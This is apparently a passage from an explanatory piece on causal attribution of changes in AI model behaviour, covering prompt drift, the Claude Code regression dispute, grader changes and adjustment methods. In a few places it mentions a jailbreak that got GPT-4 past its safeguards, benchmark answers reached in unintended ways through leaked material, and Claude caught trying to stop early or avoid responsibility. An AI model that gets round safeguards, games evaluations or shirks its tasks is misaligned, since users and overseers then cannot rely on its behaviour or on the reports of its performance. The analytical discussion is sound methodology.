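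For the median category, rates varied more within a deployment than between adjacent ones. Above the 75th percentile, they varied more between deployments. Hateful content, for example, rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, then fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2. A typical change in a rate after a release is therefore weak evidence that the new model caused it, while a very large change is better evidence.

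The team warns that the comparison is confounded because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments while each model was in use. Variation within a deployment can therefore reflect those adjustments as well as prompt drift, and variation between deployments can reflect changes in the requests as well as the model's effect.

Chance probably adds to the weekly variation. OpenAI's samples contained about 200,000 conversations for each of these three deployments, over periods of roughly four to fourteen weeks. A category with 10 violations per 100,000 conversations would average between one and five cases a week, so two weeks could easily differ by a factor of two even if nothing had changed. Replay measures drift more cleanly because it can hold the model fixed. When GPT-5.4 answered conversations from both its own deployment and GPT-5.2's, the largest difference in any category's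 rate was about 2.5-fold.

### When the model changes the prompts

Prompts can drift for reasons outside the model, but a new model can also cause people to write different prompts. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning et al., 2024) measured this in an experiment with image generators. Each participant saw a target image and tried to reproduce it by writing at least ten prompts within 25 minutes. The experiment randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2, the more capable DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them. The analysis covered 1,893 people. Each was paid $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best image ranked in the top fifth.

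For each prompt, the researchers generated ten images and averaged their similarity to the target. Without the automatic rewriting, DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users, or about 0.19 standard deviations. They also wrote 24% longer prompts, and this gap grew with successive attempts. Because assignment was random and both groups worked at the same time, neither newcomers nor the news could explain why their prompts differed.

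To divide the gain, the researchers ran both groups' prompts through both models. Writing Q(model, prompts) for the average score, the division is

- model effect = Q(DALL-E 3, DALL-E 2 users' prompts) − Q(DALL-E 2, DALL-E 2 users' prompts) = 0.0084
- prompting effect = Q(DALL-E 3, DALL-E 3 users' prompts) − Q(DALL-E 3, DALL-E 2 users' prompts) = 0.0079.

About 51% of the gain therefore came from the better model and 48% from the prompts people wrote for it, with the remainder due to rounding. The figure for prompts is less certain (p = 0.024) than the figure for the model (p < 10⁻⁸).

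The split also depends on the order of the calculation. The longer prompts scored only 0.0020 higher than the others on DALL-E 2, a difference that chance could easily explain. An analyst who changed the prompts first and the model second would attribute 12% of the gain to the prompts and 88% to the model. The adapted prompts helped mainly because DALL-E 3 could follow them, so "half the gain" is one way to divide a joint effect. Jahani and colleagues also caution that they studied only one upgrade, one kind of task and short-term learning.

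In a causal graph, arrows now run from the model to the prompts and from the prompts to the outcome. This makes prompts a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. Removing the change in prompts also removes that part of the model's effect.

If the sensitive topic grew from 5% to 10% of traffic because of a distressing news story, reweighting correctly removes that growth from a comparison of models. But suppose a new model caused the growth by seeming more sympathetic, while failing at the same rate as its predecessor on each kind of request. Reweighting would show no change, even though the release had increased failures by 31%. A developer needs the total effect, including any change in what people ask, to know how many failures a release will cause, but needs to hold the requests fixed to know whether training made the model handle the same requests less safely.

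In an ordinary log, the prompts and the model may change at the same time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that its participants used ChatGPT for an increasingly diverse range of topics, including more health and mental health questions, and that diversity rose markedly after the release of GPT-4o. The new model may have encouraged that rise, but diversity was rising steadily anyway, and anything else that changed around the release could also be a cause.

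Hicke and Tomlinson found the opposite pattern among Bing Copilot users, who pursued roughly 10–30% fewer kinds of tasks and subjects over time. The two studies cover different products and people, so neither gives a general rate at which users adapt. The Copilot users' stable habits also don't contradict the image experiment, because its participants had a target to match, immediate feedback and money at stake.

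### The same prompts can mislead too

An analyst can avoid prompt drift by giving every version of a model the same prompts, but this can still go wrong, as a dispute from 2023 shows. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 500 questions that asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become worse.

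Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version was really checking for divisors. The usual guess had changed from "prime" to "composite", so accuracy collapsed on a test made up entirely of primes.

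The test's mix of numbers served as a reference mix, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose. Only about 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, the range in question, are prime. If the test had drawn numbers at random from that range, a model that always answered "prime" would have been right 11% of the time and one that always answered "composite" 89% of the time, so the same change in behaviour would have looked like a great improvement.

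The coding test had a different flaw. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this didn't measure whether the code was correct. In a revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text from the answers and found that the share of correct solutions had risen from 52% to 70%. The original result still mattered to anyone whose software fed the answers straight into another program.

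Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). They accept that GPT-4's behaviour changed but deny that the study showed a loss of capability. James Zou, a co-author of the study, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

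A change in behaviour can itself be important for safety. On 100 questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June. With a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. The objection about prime numbers does not affect these results, though 100 questions are a narrow sample of what people might ask.

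A repeated test also needs a measure of how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Chen and colleagues measured this for a set of opinion questions. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of them in June than in March, but when they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June) of the answers differed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that this study and several later ones do not report the smallest change they could have detected.

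A small change in procedure can look like drift. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports scores that several chatbots gave the same items on different days, with two runs each day. Scores differed more between days than between the two runs on one day, and this larger difference appeared for every model after a single day. The likely cause was the order of the items, which was the same for both runs on a given day but changed at random each day. Using one order throughout would have removed this difference, and drawing a new order for every run would have made order affect the variation within each day too.

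## What if the system prompt, tools or settings changed too?

The model name in a log usually refers to a set of weights, the numbers that training produced. Users get those weights together with a system prompt, a scaffold (the software around the model, including its tools, memory handling and default settings), safety filters and the servers that run everything. A company can change any of these without changing the model's name. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* describes a faulty upgrade to Anthropic's serving software that made some of Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

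Filters can matter even more. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI obtained for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5's filters blocked some of the questions. The score was 93% when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered those questions instead, and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures.

### One name, several versions

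Such changes can break the earlier condition that an option must not come in versions that lead to different outcomes. Statisticians call this condition, together with the condition that cases don't affect one another, the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023). *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* allows different versions if they have much the same effect. A new colour scheme in a coding tool probably meets that standard, but a new default for how long the model reasons does not.

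When versions do matter, the potential outcome Y(a) needs a second label. Let Y(a, k) be the outcome if model A runs in configuration k. The average in the log is then

E[Y | A] = Σₖ P(k | A) × E[Y | A, k],

where P(k | A) is the share of A's cases that ran in configuration k. Suppose A fails on 10% of tasks when set to high reasoning effort and 14% when set to medium. If 80% of sessions use high effort in one month and 20% in the next, the failure rate rises from 10.8% to 13.2% with the same weights and the same tasks.

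Yoshikawa and Kawano (2026), in *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, accept a version-mixed average as meaningful when nobody cares about the individual versions. That average would be enough for a company that only wants to know how often last month's product failed. To learn which configuration caused the failures, an analyst needs a record of k. The two conditions from the earlier comparison of models, exchangeability and overlap, must then hold for every pairing of model and configuration.

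If the log omits the version k, Yoshikawa and Kawano propose inferring it from clusters in the outcomes. They warn that a cluster may not match any real version. In a coding log, two clusters might just be easy and hard tasks. The opposite mistake is also possible, because people who seem to respond differently to one treatment may have received different treatments under the same name (*Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, 2025). For example, a model may seem to work better for business customers only because their accounts have a higher default effort setting.

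### What 6,852 sessions showed

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed issue 42796 on the GitHub page of Claude Code. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as writing that Claude had regressed until it could not be trusted with complex engineering. A developer, benvanik (2026), provided the data and also posted the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The analysis, which Claude wrote, covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. They contain 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the agent reads a file, edits one or runs a command.

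| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 8–23 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible reversals ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Measuring how much the model reasoned was harder, because the reasoning text disappeared from the stored transcripts between 5 and 12 March. Each block of reasoning still had a signature field. In 7,146 blocks that contained both, the lengths of the signature and the text had a correlation of 0.971, so the analysis used signature length to estimate the length of the reasoning. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters up to 8 February to 720 in late February, and was about 600 after 12 March.

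The analysis concluded that the hiding of reasoning "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality, and that shallower reasoning had led the model to edit code before understanding it. It also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to server load.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on the GitHub issue and, as bcherny, on the forum Hacker News. He said that the setting only hid reasoning from the display and did not affect the reasoning itself. Anyone analysing local transcripts would find the text missing and might conclude that the model had stopped thinking. He also named two changes that could have reduced reasoning. Claude Code adopted "adaptive thinking", in which the model controls how long it reasons, on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then lowered the default effort in early March.

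Cherny's point about the display refutes the claim that hiding the reasoning caused the decline, but it doesn't explain away the decline itself. Estimated reasoning had already fallen by 67% in late February, when the transcripts still contained all the text. The timing fits the change to adaptive thinking well, since the analysis's baseline ends the day before it. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so at least the first days of the baseline must come from an earlier model.

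The developer's work also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In March he ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects, and a quarter of that month's requests came from a system of cooperating agents. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341, although he typed about the same number of prompts. The analysis attributes part of this increase to the expansion and the rest to repeated corrections. Its percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the early period and nearly 15,000 in the later one. Comparing only sessions that ran alone within a single project would have removed some of these differences.

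The analyst replied to Cherny that the problem persisted with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. If so, neither change could fully explain it. But the published tables don't separate sessions by setting, so they can't confirm this.

Another user's complaint was easier to investigate. Cherny read five of this user's transcripts and reported that every request had been sent with high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. He suspected adaptive thinking, because the model had not reasoned in the turns where it invented facts but had reasoned at length in the turns it got right. That comparison is weaker evidence, since the turns posed different problems and the user had picked sessions that went badly. The user switched adaptive thinking off and soon reported further poor results.

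### Three changes on three schedules

Three weeks after Laurenzo's complaint, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the wider complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. According to the update, developers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. Anthropic knew from its tests that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays, but it misjudged how users would feel about the trade-off. It reversed the change on 7 April.

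On 26 March Anthropic made a change meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted earlier reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its previous choices. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's allowances faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

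The last change, on 16 April, added a system prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

A hypothetical example shows how these changes could be hard to tell apart. Suppose Claude Code normally fails on 10% of tasks. Lower effort adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate in the 70% of sessions that keep the default, the bug adds 10 points in the 10% of sessions resumed after a long break, and the brevity instruction adds 1 point in every session.

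| Period | Changes in force | Overall failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 4 March | None | 10.0% |
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | 11.4% |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort and bug | 12.4% |
| 7–9 April | Bug | 11.0% |
| 10–15 April | None | 10.0% |
| 16–19 April | Brevity instruction | 11.0% |

The overall failure rate changes little, and it is 11% in two periods with entirely different causes. Individual users' experiences vary much more. A user who keeps the default effort setting and returns to an old session in late March has a 22% failure rate, while one who has chosen high effort and always starts a new session notices no change until 16 April. When both complain online, readers see one broad, erratic decline. Anthropic says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

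Internal use didn't reveal the problem at first, partly because staff were running different builds from the public (InfoQ, 2026). The bug also appeared only after a session had been idle, which ordinary tests don't include. Two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Finding the cause took more than a week. The brevity instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing because the evaluations in use showed no decline.

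Anthropic's account supports the complaint that something had gone wrong, but it leaves much of Laurenzo's evidence unexplained. Her data end on 1 April, before the brevity instruction was added and less than a week after the bug appeared. The steepest fall in estimated reasoning happened in February, before any of the three changes. Adaptive thinking, the new model and the developer's new way of working are all still possible causes, and we can't tell from the logs alone how much each contributed to the decline.

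Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the problems came from the scaffold, not the models. Some users of other scaffolds had similar complaints, including Peter_Jaeger in *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor. These users might have noticed a problem with the model or changes in their own tools, or they might have been influenced by a widespread complaint. Running a fixed set of tasks regularly through the API and each scaffold would have helped to separate these explanations.

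### Removing the prompt one line at a time

Anthropic found the harm from the brevity instruction through ablation, running the same evaluations with and without individual lines of the system prompt. When the instruction was present, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, which came from a broader set than Anthropic had used before. Since the model, tasks and scaffold stayed the same, neither users nor their choice of work could explain the difference. Anthropic could not have made this comparison from logs for Opus 4.7, because that model reached Claude Code on the same day as the instruction.

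A drop of this size is easy to miss. An evaluator needs about 2,900 independent runs with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 77%. Testing many lines on many evaluations also produces some apparent drops by chance. The same drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation here. However, one evaluation can't show how much worse the product became for users over those four days.

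Removing one line at a time can also miss harm that involves several lines. Suppose two lines both ask for brevity, and a model scores 80 without them and 77 with either or both. Removing one line leaves the score at 77, so each appears harmless until an evaluator removes both. This problem matters in practice, because Anthropic says its instruction did its damage in combination with other prompt changes. A prompt of 20 lines has 190 pairs and more than a million possible subsets, so evaluators have to choose combinations of lines that seem likely to interact.

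### When the measurement changes

A recorded failure rate depends on the grader as well as the model:

recorded rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of successes wrongly flagged.

Suppose a model violates a policy in 1% of conversations. The old grader catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, so the recorded rate is 0.70%. A new grader catches 90% of violations with the same rate of false alarms, so the recorded rate rises by 43%, to 1.00%, although the model has not changed. *A Causal Research Pipeline and Tutorial for Psychologists and Social Scientists* (2022) cites an argument that SUTVA requires both treatment and outcome to be free of measurement error.

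Real changes of this kind can be small. Anthropic lowered the published score of a multi-agent version of Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved checking process had flagged 11 answers that the system reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic reran those questions without the leaked material, the system still answered 8 correctly.

A larger apparent change intensified the Claude Code dispute. On 12 April the operators of a benchmark called BridgeBench announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from 30 (VentureBeat, 2026). On the six tasks in both runs, he found a fall from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one invented answer. Also, none of Anthropic's three changes was in force between 10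 and 16 April, the period in which the announcement was made.

Laurenzo's evidence has a similar problem. One of its most striking figures comes from a script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility. The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But benvanik added its phrases in response to particular incidents and describes it as unnecessary in the earlier period. If the script did not yet exist, it could not have recorded any earlier attempts. Running it over all the stored transcripts would give a fairer comparison, although it would still be better at finding the March failures because its phrases were chosen from them.

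The same remedy works for graders. Running both the old and new graders on a sample from each period shows how much of the change comes from grading. This works only if the text has been kept. Claude Code deletes its local logs after 30 days by default, as Willison noted in 2025, so many users who became suspicious in April had no February logs to compare.

### What the log has to record

Dates and model names were not enough to settle the Claude Code dispute. To support later attribution, a log must record the following for every response, since any of these details can change within a conversation.

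| What to record | What it would help to settle |
| --- | --- |
| Exact system prompt, or a version number linked to its full text | Did the response come before or after the brevity instruction? |
| Scaffold version, including tools and memory handling | Did the session run on a build with the reasoning bug? |
| Settings actually sent to the model, and whether the user chose them | Did a lower default reach this user? |
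| Router or filter decision, and the model that finally answered | Did Opus 4.8 write an answer logged under Fable 5's name? |
| Experiment flags, with the chance of assignment to each option | Was this user in a trial that others were not? |
| Grader version and what the log hides or omits | Did behaviour change, or only the measurement? |

The log has to record exact version numbers. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April to 2.1.116 on 20 April, so a monthly label would cover many scaffolds. The log also has to record both what someone requested and what the system did. In Claude Code, a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 appeared as a separate event, so evaluators who read only the answers could not see it.

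The effort setting doesn't show how much a system with adaptive thinking actually reasoned, so the log should record the amount of reasoning in each turn. This amount can help explain how the setting affects quality, but it is a mediator, so an analyst should not adjust for it when estimating the setting's total effect.

Experiment flags are easy to overlook because a trial may reach few people. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic tested one change to its subscription plans on about 2% of new sign-ups. Flags can also differ for the users about whom a company has the least data. According to VentureBeat's account of a reply from Cherny, turning off telemetry in Claude Code, which sends usage data to Anthropic, also turned off experiment flags. The system then stored some of these users' context for reuse for a shorter time by default.

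Even complete records can't be used to separate the effects of changes that always occur together. Every Claude Code session with Opus 4.7 between 16 and 20 April had the brevity instruction, so overlap fails because there are no sessions from those days with the new model and without the instruction. Opus 4.6 received the instruction too, so comparing its sessions from before and after 16 April gives a partial check on the instruction's effect, though prompt drift could contribute to any difference. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts, which would let analysts compare users who have a release with users who don't have it yet. Releasing the model and the prompt on different days, or giving each to a separate random group, would make it possible to distinguish their effects.

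## Can adjusting for recorded differences recover the true effect?

A log that records the model, the settings and the kind of task lets an analyst compare cases that were alike before anyone chose a model. Statisticians call this adjustment. In the two-model example, adjustment corrected a false 5.2-point advantage for A to the true 3.5-point advantage for B. But that example had a single confounder with two values, and the log recorded it without error. Researchers have tested adjustment on real data by comparing its results with those of randomised experiments.

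### Four ways to adjust

Let x be a task's recorded features (only its difficulty in the example), and let D be 1 if B handled the task and 0 if A did.

Regression adjustment fills in the missing outcomes with predictions. The analyst estimates each model's failure rate for each value of x, written μ(A, x) and μ(B, x), and averages the predicted difference over all n tasks:

average effect = (1/n) Σᵢ [μ(A, xᵢ) − μ(B, xᵢ)].

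With the example's two kinds of task, this is the calculation that gave 3.5 points earlier.

A common shortcut is to fit one linear equation with a single coefficient for the choice of model. This assumes that the choice has the same effect on every task, whereas here the effect is 2 points on easy tasks and 5 on hard ones. The coefficient is still 3.5, but only because the router's split was equally uneven for both kinds of task. If the router had sent half the easy tasks and 90% of the hard ones to B, the coefficient would be about 2.8, because linear regression gives more weight to the kind of task that the router split more evenly.

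Matching uses real outcomes instead of predictions. The analyst pairs each task i with a similar task m(i) that the other model handled, and calculates

average effect = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ (Yᵢ − Yₘ₍ᵢ₎),

where sᵢ is 1 if A handled task i and −1 if B did. An analyst who finds matches only for A's tasks will get 2.6 points, and one who finds them only for B's will get 4.4, the same two figures as in the May and June comparison. Matching all 2,000 gives 3.5.

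When a log records many features, few tasks match on all of them. In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) describe a 1983 result that avoids this problem. If adjusting for the recorded features is enough to remove confounding, then so is adjusting for the propensity alone, which is a task's chance of going to B given those features. An analyst can therefore match tasks that had the same propensity, even if their recorded features differ.

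Inverse propensity weighting uses the propensity more directly. If e(x) is the chance that a task with features x went to B, the estimated failure rates are

E[Y(b)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ Yᵢ / e(xᵢ) and E[Y(a)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − Dᵢ) Yᵢ / (1 − e(xᵢ)).

If a task was unlikely to go to the model that handled it, it counts several times, because it represents similar tasks that went to the other model. In the example, the probability that a task goes to B (its propensity) is 0.2 for easy tasks and 0.8 for hard ones.

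| Model and task | Failures in the log | Chance of reaching that model | Failures after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, easy | 32 | 0.8 | 40 |
| A, hard | 40 | 0.2 | 200 |
| B, easy | 4 | 0.2 | 20 |
| B, hard | 120 | 0.8 | 150 |

After weighting, A has 240 failures in 2,000 tasks (12%) and B has 170 (8.5%), which are the true rates. An analyst working from a log of ordinary use has to estimate the propensities, whereas a company that randomises knows them.

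The doubly robust estimator combines a prediction with a weighted correction for the prediction's errors:

E[Y(b)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ [μ(B, xᵢ) + Dᵢ (Yᵢ − μ(B, xᵢ)) / e(xᵢ)].

Suppose the analyst's outcome model ignores difficulty and predicts that B fails on 12.4% of all tasks. With the right propensities, the correction is −3.9 points, so the estimate is 8.5%. If instead the outcome model is right but the analyst wrongly sets every propensity to 0.5, the prediction errors average zero within each kind of task, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again 8.5%. If the outcome model and the propensities are both wrong in these ways, the estimate is 12.4%, the misleading rate in the raw log.

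The name "doubly robust" refers only to these two kinds of modelling error. All four methods assume that no unrecorded confounder remains, which statisticians write as

(Y(a), Y(b)) ⊥ D | X.

In words, among tasks with the same recorded features, the choice of model is unrelated to how the task would have turned out under either model. The methods also need overlap. Where overlap is thin, weighting produces very large weights, as reweighting to a fixed mix can. Analysts therefore often trim the data by dropping cases whose propensity is close to 0 or 1, and accept an answer that applies only to the remaining cases.

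### When the confounder is text

A conversation log doesn't record task difficulty, so the analyst must infer from the user's message how hard the task was and what the user wanted. Frauen and colleagues treat the prompt itself as the confounder in routing and leave open whether the prompt and the rest of the logged context are enough to remove the confounding.

A classifier usually reads the opening message and assigns a label. Suppose it labels the tasks in the example as easy or hard, and its mistakes are random. The analyst then adjusts for the label instead of the true difficulty.

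| Share of labels that are correct | Estimated difference, A minus B |
| --- | --- |
| No adjustment | −5.2 points |
| 80% | −2.9 points |
| 90% | −0.6 points |
| 95% | +1.2 points |
| 100% | +3.5 points |

Even with 90% of the labels correct, the adjusted comparison ranks the worse model higher. With 95% correct, it ranks the better model higher but shows only a third of the true difference. This happens because each model's "easy" tasks include some hard ones, and B's include far more of them than A's.

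An analyst can avoid this problem by using the router's own records. If the router chose models based on a difficulty score, the analyst should adjust for that score, even if it measures difficulty badly. Tasks with the same score had the same chance of reaching each model, whatever their true difficulty. When a person picks the model, there is no such score to adjust for.

Intent can be harder to infer than difficulty. Two people may open by asking about a dangerous drug combination in exactly the same words, one to avoid it and the other to use it. No classifier could tell them apart from those opening messages alone. If the second person chose a model because it was known for answering anything, intent affected both the choice of model and how the conversation developed.

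Using more of the text does not always help. A coding product might add the same sentence to every prompt and always use model B. A propensity model fitted to the full text would then give those prompts a propensity close to 1, which leaves almost no overlap. If the sentence has no bearing on whether a task fails, the analyst should remove it before estimating the propensity.

### Adjusting for what came later

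The rest of the conversation contains many clues to difficulty and intent, but the model's first reply has influenced it. Imbens and Xu repeat a warning from the 1980s against adjusting for anything the treatment may have changed.

Adjustment can remove the effect it is meant to recover. Suppose A's first reply annoys 40% of users and B's annoys 20%. With either model, conversations fail 30% of the time if the user is annoyed and 10% otherwise. A therefore fails in 18% of conversations and B in 14%. But if the analyst compares the models separately among annoyed users and among the rest, the difference disappears, because annoyance is a mediator: the choice of model affects failure through it.

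The adjustment can also create an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose a coin toss chose the model and the choice makes no difference to failure. Half the tasks are hard and fail 25% of the time, the other half are easy and fail 5% of the time, and the log doesn't record which is which. Half of A's users are annoyed, whatever the task. Half of B's users are annoyed on hard tasks, but only 10% on easy ones. B's annoyed users were therefore mostly doing hard tasks, so the failure rate among annoyed users is 22% with B and 15% with A. Annoyance is a collider, like the user ratings in the earlier example about work and personal conversations.

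Safe candidates for adjustment are variables settled before the model was chosen, such as the user's task and history with the product. The opening message isn't always safe to adjust for, because people may write differently for a stronger model, as they did in the image-generator experiment.

### Training on a log with a known confounder

Confounding also matters when developers train a model on logs. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) studies training in which the signal is an outcome from ordinary use, such as the votes an answer received on a website.

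On Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, answers posted on Mondays scored higher than those posted on Fridays. Questions showed the same pattern, and their scores rose and fell with page views, so heavier traffic is a likelier cause than better writing. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a language model to prefer higher-scoring answers. The word "Happy" appeared in 21.2% of its responses. It appeared in 13.7% of responses from a model trained only to imitate the answers, close to the one-in-seven share of Mondays. Training on the scores therefore made the first model favour a phrase that had no effect on them.

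Loghmani also ran a test where the answer was known, using the news site Upworthy's randomised tests of alternative headlines. Loghmani kept one headline at random from each test, to imitate an ordinary log, and trained a model to predict its click rate. The model was then scored on how well it picked the better headline in pairs from other tests. Its AUC was 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on the full experiments scored 0.82. The first model learned from only about 26% of the headlines, which may explain part of the gap.

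The results also depended on the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The strength that gave the best click predictions on fresh log data did not give the best ranking of headlines. Click rates varied by month, so a model could improve its predictions by picking up traces of the month in the text, even though the month did not affect which headline was better.

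Loghmani's remedy, DeconfoundLM, assumes that the outcome is a sum:

outcome = g(text, other features) + h(confounders) + noise.

DeconfoundLM estimates h, subtracts it from the outcome, and trains the language model on what is left. Loghmani tested it on simulated scores for sports headlines, which equaled the headline's sentiment plus a tenth of the team's popularity. In the harder version, popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, so more positive headlines tended to have slightly lower scores. Training on the raw score barely raised the average sentiment of generated headlines, from 0.45 to 0.49. Supplying popularity as an extra input gave 0.49 or 0.52, depending on where it entered the model. DeconfoundLM reached 0.85, close to the 0.88 from training on sentiment itself with some noise added.

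This is a favourable test because the simulation follows the same sum that the method assumes. DeconfoundLM also removes only confounders that someone has identified and recorded. Loghmani points out that with the real headlines it was impossible to tell whether the month was purely a confounder. Upworthy's editors may have changed over time, and better editors would write better headlines. Subtracting the month's effect would then remove part of what the model should learn.

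### A Windows feature tested two ways

In early December 2022, Microsoft ran an experiment on a Windows feature that owners had been able to switch on themselves for some months. Among devices whose owners had not switched it on, Microsoft turned it on for a random subset and withheld it from the rest for two weeks. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) compares this experiment with an opt-in sample of similar devices, whose owners chose whether to switch the feature on. The experiment included 435,170 devices, 2.6% of them with the feature, and the opt-in sample included 445,286, 4.5% of them with it.

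The recorded characteristics included how much each device was used, its owner's past engagement, its region, its manufacturer and its hardware. Young and Dillon do not say what the feature was, so that Microsoft could publish the data. They studied two outcomes. One was a general measure of device performance that the feature was not designed to change. The other was a yes-or-no outcome that it was designed to change. On the general measure, they obtained these estimates of the feature's effect:

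| Estimate | All devices | After trimming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment, raw difference | 0.433 | 0.309 |
| Experiment, adjusted (the benchmark) | 0.205 | 0.210 |
| Opt-in sample, raw difference | 1.208 | 0.552 |
| Opt-in sample, adjusted | 0.247 | 0.206 |

The trimming removed devices with an estimated propensity below 0.026 or above 0.974. This cut the opt-in sample by 32%, and nearly all the removed devices lacked the feature. Trimming alone more than halved the raw difference. Young and Dillon then chose the settings for their predictive models that worked best on data not used to fit them, and averaged 50 versions of each model. The doubly robust estimate was 0.206, compared with the benchmark of 0.210. They also tried linear regression, separate outcome models, matching and weighting, and the 95% confidence interval from every method contained the benchmark.

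Carelessness at either step made the estimates less reliable. Without trimming, only the doubly robust interval still contained the benchmark. With the worst-fitting predictive models, even the doubly robust estimate was no better than the raw difference. A random forest, a common machine-learning method, gave an estimate of −55.4 with its default settings because a few cases received enormous weights. An analyst with no experiment to check against can still catch such failures by testing how well each model predicts new data. Loghmani's headline models don't contradict this advice, because they predicted clicks from text that carried traces of the confounder, whereas Young and Dillon predicted outcomes from the confounders in order to remove their influence.

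However, the experimental benchmark is not fully independent of the adjustment it is used to test. Adjustment should hardly change the estimate from a large randomised experiment, but here it reduced the estimate from 0.433 to 0.205. Of the devices that received the feature, 49.5% had highly engaged owners, compared with 44.9% of the others. This gap is about ten times what chance would typically produce in a sample of this size, although Young and Dillon report that the experiment passed a standard check for balance. The close agreement therefore comes partly from applying the same adjustment to both samples. It is also unclear when usage, one of the recorded characteristics, was measured. According to one passage, the figures come from the weeks before the experiment, but according to the list of variables, they come from the experiment itself, when the feature could have affected them.

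None of the methods worked for the outcome that the feature was designed to change. The best estimate from the opt-in sample was a 54% decline in the probability of the outcome, compared with 43% in the experimental benchmark. Adjustment barely changed the raw difference. Young and Dillon suspect an unrecorded confounder, and they note that the recorded characteristics were almost useless for predicting this outcome among devices with the feature. Microsoft's product team had chosen those characteristics for general use, so they were probably better suited to general performance than to this outcome.

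The two groups may also have received different versions of the treatment. Owners who opted in had switched the feature on before the two weeks began, while the experimental devices had just received it. If the effect grows with time, the opt-in sample would show a larger decline even without a confounder.

The opt-in estimates correctly ranked the groups of devices from least to most affected, but they were too large. They ranged from an average fall of 41 percentage points to one of 56, while the experiment found falls of 23 to 46. A company could have used the opt-in estimates to decide which devices should get the feature first, but not to estimate the size of its effect.

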